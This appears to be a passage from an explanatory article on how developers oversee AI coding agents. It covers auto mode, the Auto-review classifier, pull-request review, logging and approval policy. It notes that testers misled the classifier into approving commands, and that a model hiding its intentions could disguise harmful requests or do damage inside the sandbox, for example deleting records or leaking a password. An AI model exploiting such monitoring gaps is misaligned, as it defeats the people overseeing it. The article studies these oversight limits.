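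In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic acknowledges that the system is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every prompt. Such developers might catch more than the classifier does, but nobody has measured how well they perform. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

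Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called an agent's own questions an important form of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask them. Working without these stops makes sense when a developer leaves an agent running overnight, but a misunderstanding that one question could have cleared up may then affect hours of work.

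Letting users write rules in advance has not proved an easy substitute for asking permission. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

Much of the remaining human work is checking what the agent has finished. Developers usually do this through a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code. Reviewing one change interrupts people less than approving a hundred commands, but the amount of code to review can overwhelm them too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. OpenAI says that an AI reviewer checks every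 pull request at the company.

A pull request also shows only the code. If the agent deleted the wrong reminders or sent a password to an outside server while writing it, the proposed change may not show it. Logs could reveal this afterwards, but only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants them to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in this position, though its approval figures support its argument against requiring approval for every action. Monitoring and intervention work for edits, which a developer can inspect and reverse, but not for a message that has already reached a thousand patients.

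Claude Code lets users require a permission prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The developer at the clinic could require prompts for the commands that delete records and publish the website. She would have two prompts to read, and the agent would do the rest of the job without asking.
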